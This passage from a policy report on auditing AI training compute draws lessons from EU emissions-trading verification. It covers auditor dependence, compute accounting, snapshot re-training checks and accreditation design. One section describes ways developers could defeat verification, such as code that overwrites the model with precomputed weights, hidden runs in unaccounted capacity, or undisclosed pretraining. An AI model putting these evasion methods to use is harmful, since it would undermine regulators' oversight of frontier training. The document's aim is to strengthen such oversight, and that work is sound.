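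An auditor with few clients also depends more on each one. The average ETS verifier has about 93 installations, so losing one means losing about 1% of its clients. If three firms shared six AI developers equally, losing one developer would halve a firm's income from compute audits. A large accounting firm could easily survive that, but it might have consulting contracts with the same developer to protect. The ETS record may therefore understate how much pressure a compute auditor would face.

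On the other hand, a regulator responsible for six developers would notice every change of auditor, whereas the Italian operator's change of verifier was easy to overlook among thousands of installations. The regulator could ask both the old and the new auditor for their papers the same week.

### What outside records can confirm

Compute has partial equivalents of the gas supplier's meter at the paper mill. A developer that rents chips receives bills showing how many it used and for how long, and manufacturers publish the chips' peak speeds. In the example, these sources would confirm three of the four numbers and show that the run used at most 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

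Utilisation is the fourth number, and the cloud company's bill doesn't show it. An auditor trying to confirm a reported 38% would have to rule out 38.6%. Electricity records would help show that the chips were busy, but they are unlikely to distinguish two levels so close together. Most of the evidence for utilisation comes from the developer's own logs, much as the evidence for the carbon content of mixed waste comes from the operator's own samples.

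Some developers have no independent supplier. Google designs its own AI chips and trains models in its own data centres, so the bill and the report would come from the same company.

Outside records are least useful for detecting undeclared training, the equivalent of a second boiler that a mill hasn't reported. One proposed solution is compute accounting, in which an auditor adds up all the declared and verified uses of a company's chips and checks whether the remaining capacity is enough for a hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could issue receipts for their work, which a developer could combine to show that it had not trained a model above a given threshold.

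The method becomes less conclusive as companies grow. A company with 20,000 of the example's chips, running all year at 40% utilisation, performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If auditors could account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for an undeclared run above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. For a small company the records can be decisive, because reaching the threshold within a year would take at least 317 such chips, even running constantly at full speed.

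Compute does have one advantage over emissions, which can't be measured again once they are released. A developer can keep snapshots of a model from throughout its training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a verifier could pick pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random and repeat the training between them. If the result matches the later snapshot, the verifier has strong evidence about that stretch of training, including how many operations it took.

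Developers could try to cheat this check too. The same work describes an attack in which the supposed training code overwrites the model with values prepared in advance. It also notes that part of the approach doesn't apply when the training data are generated during training, as in some reinforcement learning. If a declared run began from a model the developer had already trained elsewhere, repeating the declared stretches would not reveal the earlier compute.

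### Four designs and the evidence for them

The ETS and Gujarat provide some evidence about four ways to make audits more reliable, but it is uneven.

| Design | Best evidence in favour | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-audits | Gujarat, where repeat readings exposed false reports | The experiment combined them with other changes |
| Mandatory reporting of findings | Verifiers' own files in France held findings that their statements omitted | Italy's standard forms were mostly empty |
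| Regulator-assigned auditors | Gujarat, as part of the same package | A weak European comparison found no benefit |
| Published sanction data | No direct evidence | ETS counts without names or reasons reveal little |

Random re-audits have the strongest case of the four designs, because they both deter careless work and measure how common it is. The other three can't measure accuracy by themselves. Re-audits also look manageable for training compute. Repeating a randomly chosen 1% of the example run would occupy the same 5,000 chips for about 14 hours. The whole audit would take more resources than that, because the second auditor would need secure access to the data and software and would also have to look for undeclared runs.

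Mandatory reporting is cheaper than re-audits, and the regulator needs the reports to choose which audits to examine more closely. Auditors should have to report the utilisation figure and its source, any operations left out, every error the developer corrected during the audit, and the distance from the threshold. Corrected errors should be included because ETS verification reports can omit them. But auditors choose what to enter, so reporting works better when combined with re-audits.

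The case for assigned auditors is harder to judge. Assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm, which is a particular danger in a market with so few clients. But if only three firms had the skills and security arrangements to audit a frontier developer, random assignment would rotate work among the same three, and a poor firm would keep receiving it. A central fund that paid auditors a fixed fee might deliver much of the benefit even if developers kept some say in the choice, but nobody has tested that arrangement separately.

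Publishing sanctions should be the lowest priority if money or political effort is limited. Sanction data would be more useful if accreditors added the reason, the audits affected and the size of any error. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report yearly on the auditor market and auditors' independence from the AI industry. These reports could reveal a shortage of auditors early, but they would not measure auditors' accuracy.

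*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside checks of developers' safety and security claims. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, it recommends accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. National accreditation bodies already play a similar role in the ETS. Their record suggests that an auditor of AI auditors would add much more if it repeated some audits than if it only inspected files.

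### Is it too early to accredit compute auditors?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, argued in a letter against SB 813 that it is too early for California to designate AI auditors. It said the state had not decided which uses of AI need independent checks or what an audit should examine, and that methods vary with the system, the risk and the purpose. It warned that designating auditors now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best. The association also objected that the bill sets few minimum qualifications, requiring no particular experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods, even though customers and courts may treat the state's designation as a mark of quality.

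The association has an interest in the outcome, since its members include companies that might face audits. Not all members agree with it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI, a member, supported both California laws. The association's argument still deserves an answer on its merits, and it also applies to compute. Auditors can't apply a consistent standard while two accepted methods may differ by half and the official margin of error is 30%.

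The ETS record gives some support for starting compute audits before their methods are settled. The first ETS verifiers started work before the EU had common rules for them, and their early reports exposed misunderstandings and gaps in permits. Had the EU waited for settled methods, it would have learned about many of these problems later.

But the ETS improved mainly in its procedures, and it started with an easier task than compute audits would, because there were already established ways to measure fuel use and carbon content. It could also correct some mistakes later, as in Nordzucker's case. If a developer wrongly reports that a model is below the threshold, it may release the model without the required safeguards, and a corrected report cannot undo what happened in the meantime.

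The objection is therefore stronger against permanent accreditation than against starting audits. A regulator could define which operations count, give a few auditors provisional accreditation for two years, and have second auditors repeat all their work while there are few reports. It could renew only auditors that also found most of the known errors in test records. Taking provisional accreditation away from an auditor that failed is much easier than taking away full accreditation that several developers have come to depend on.
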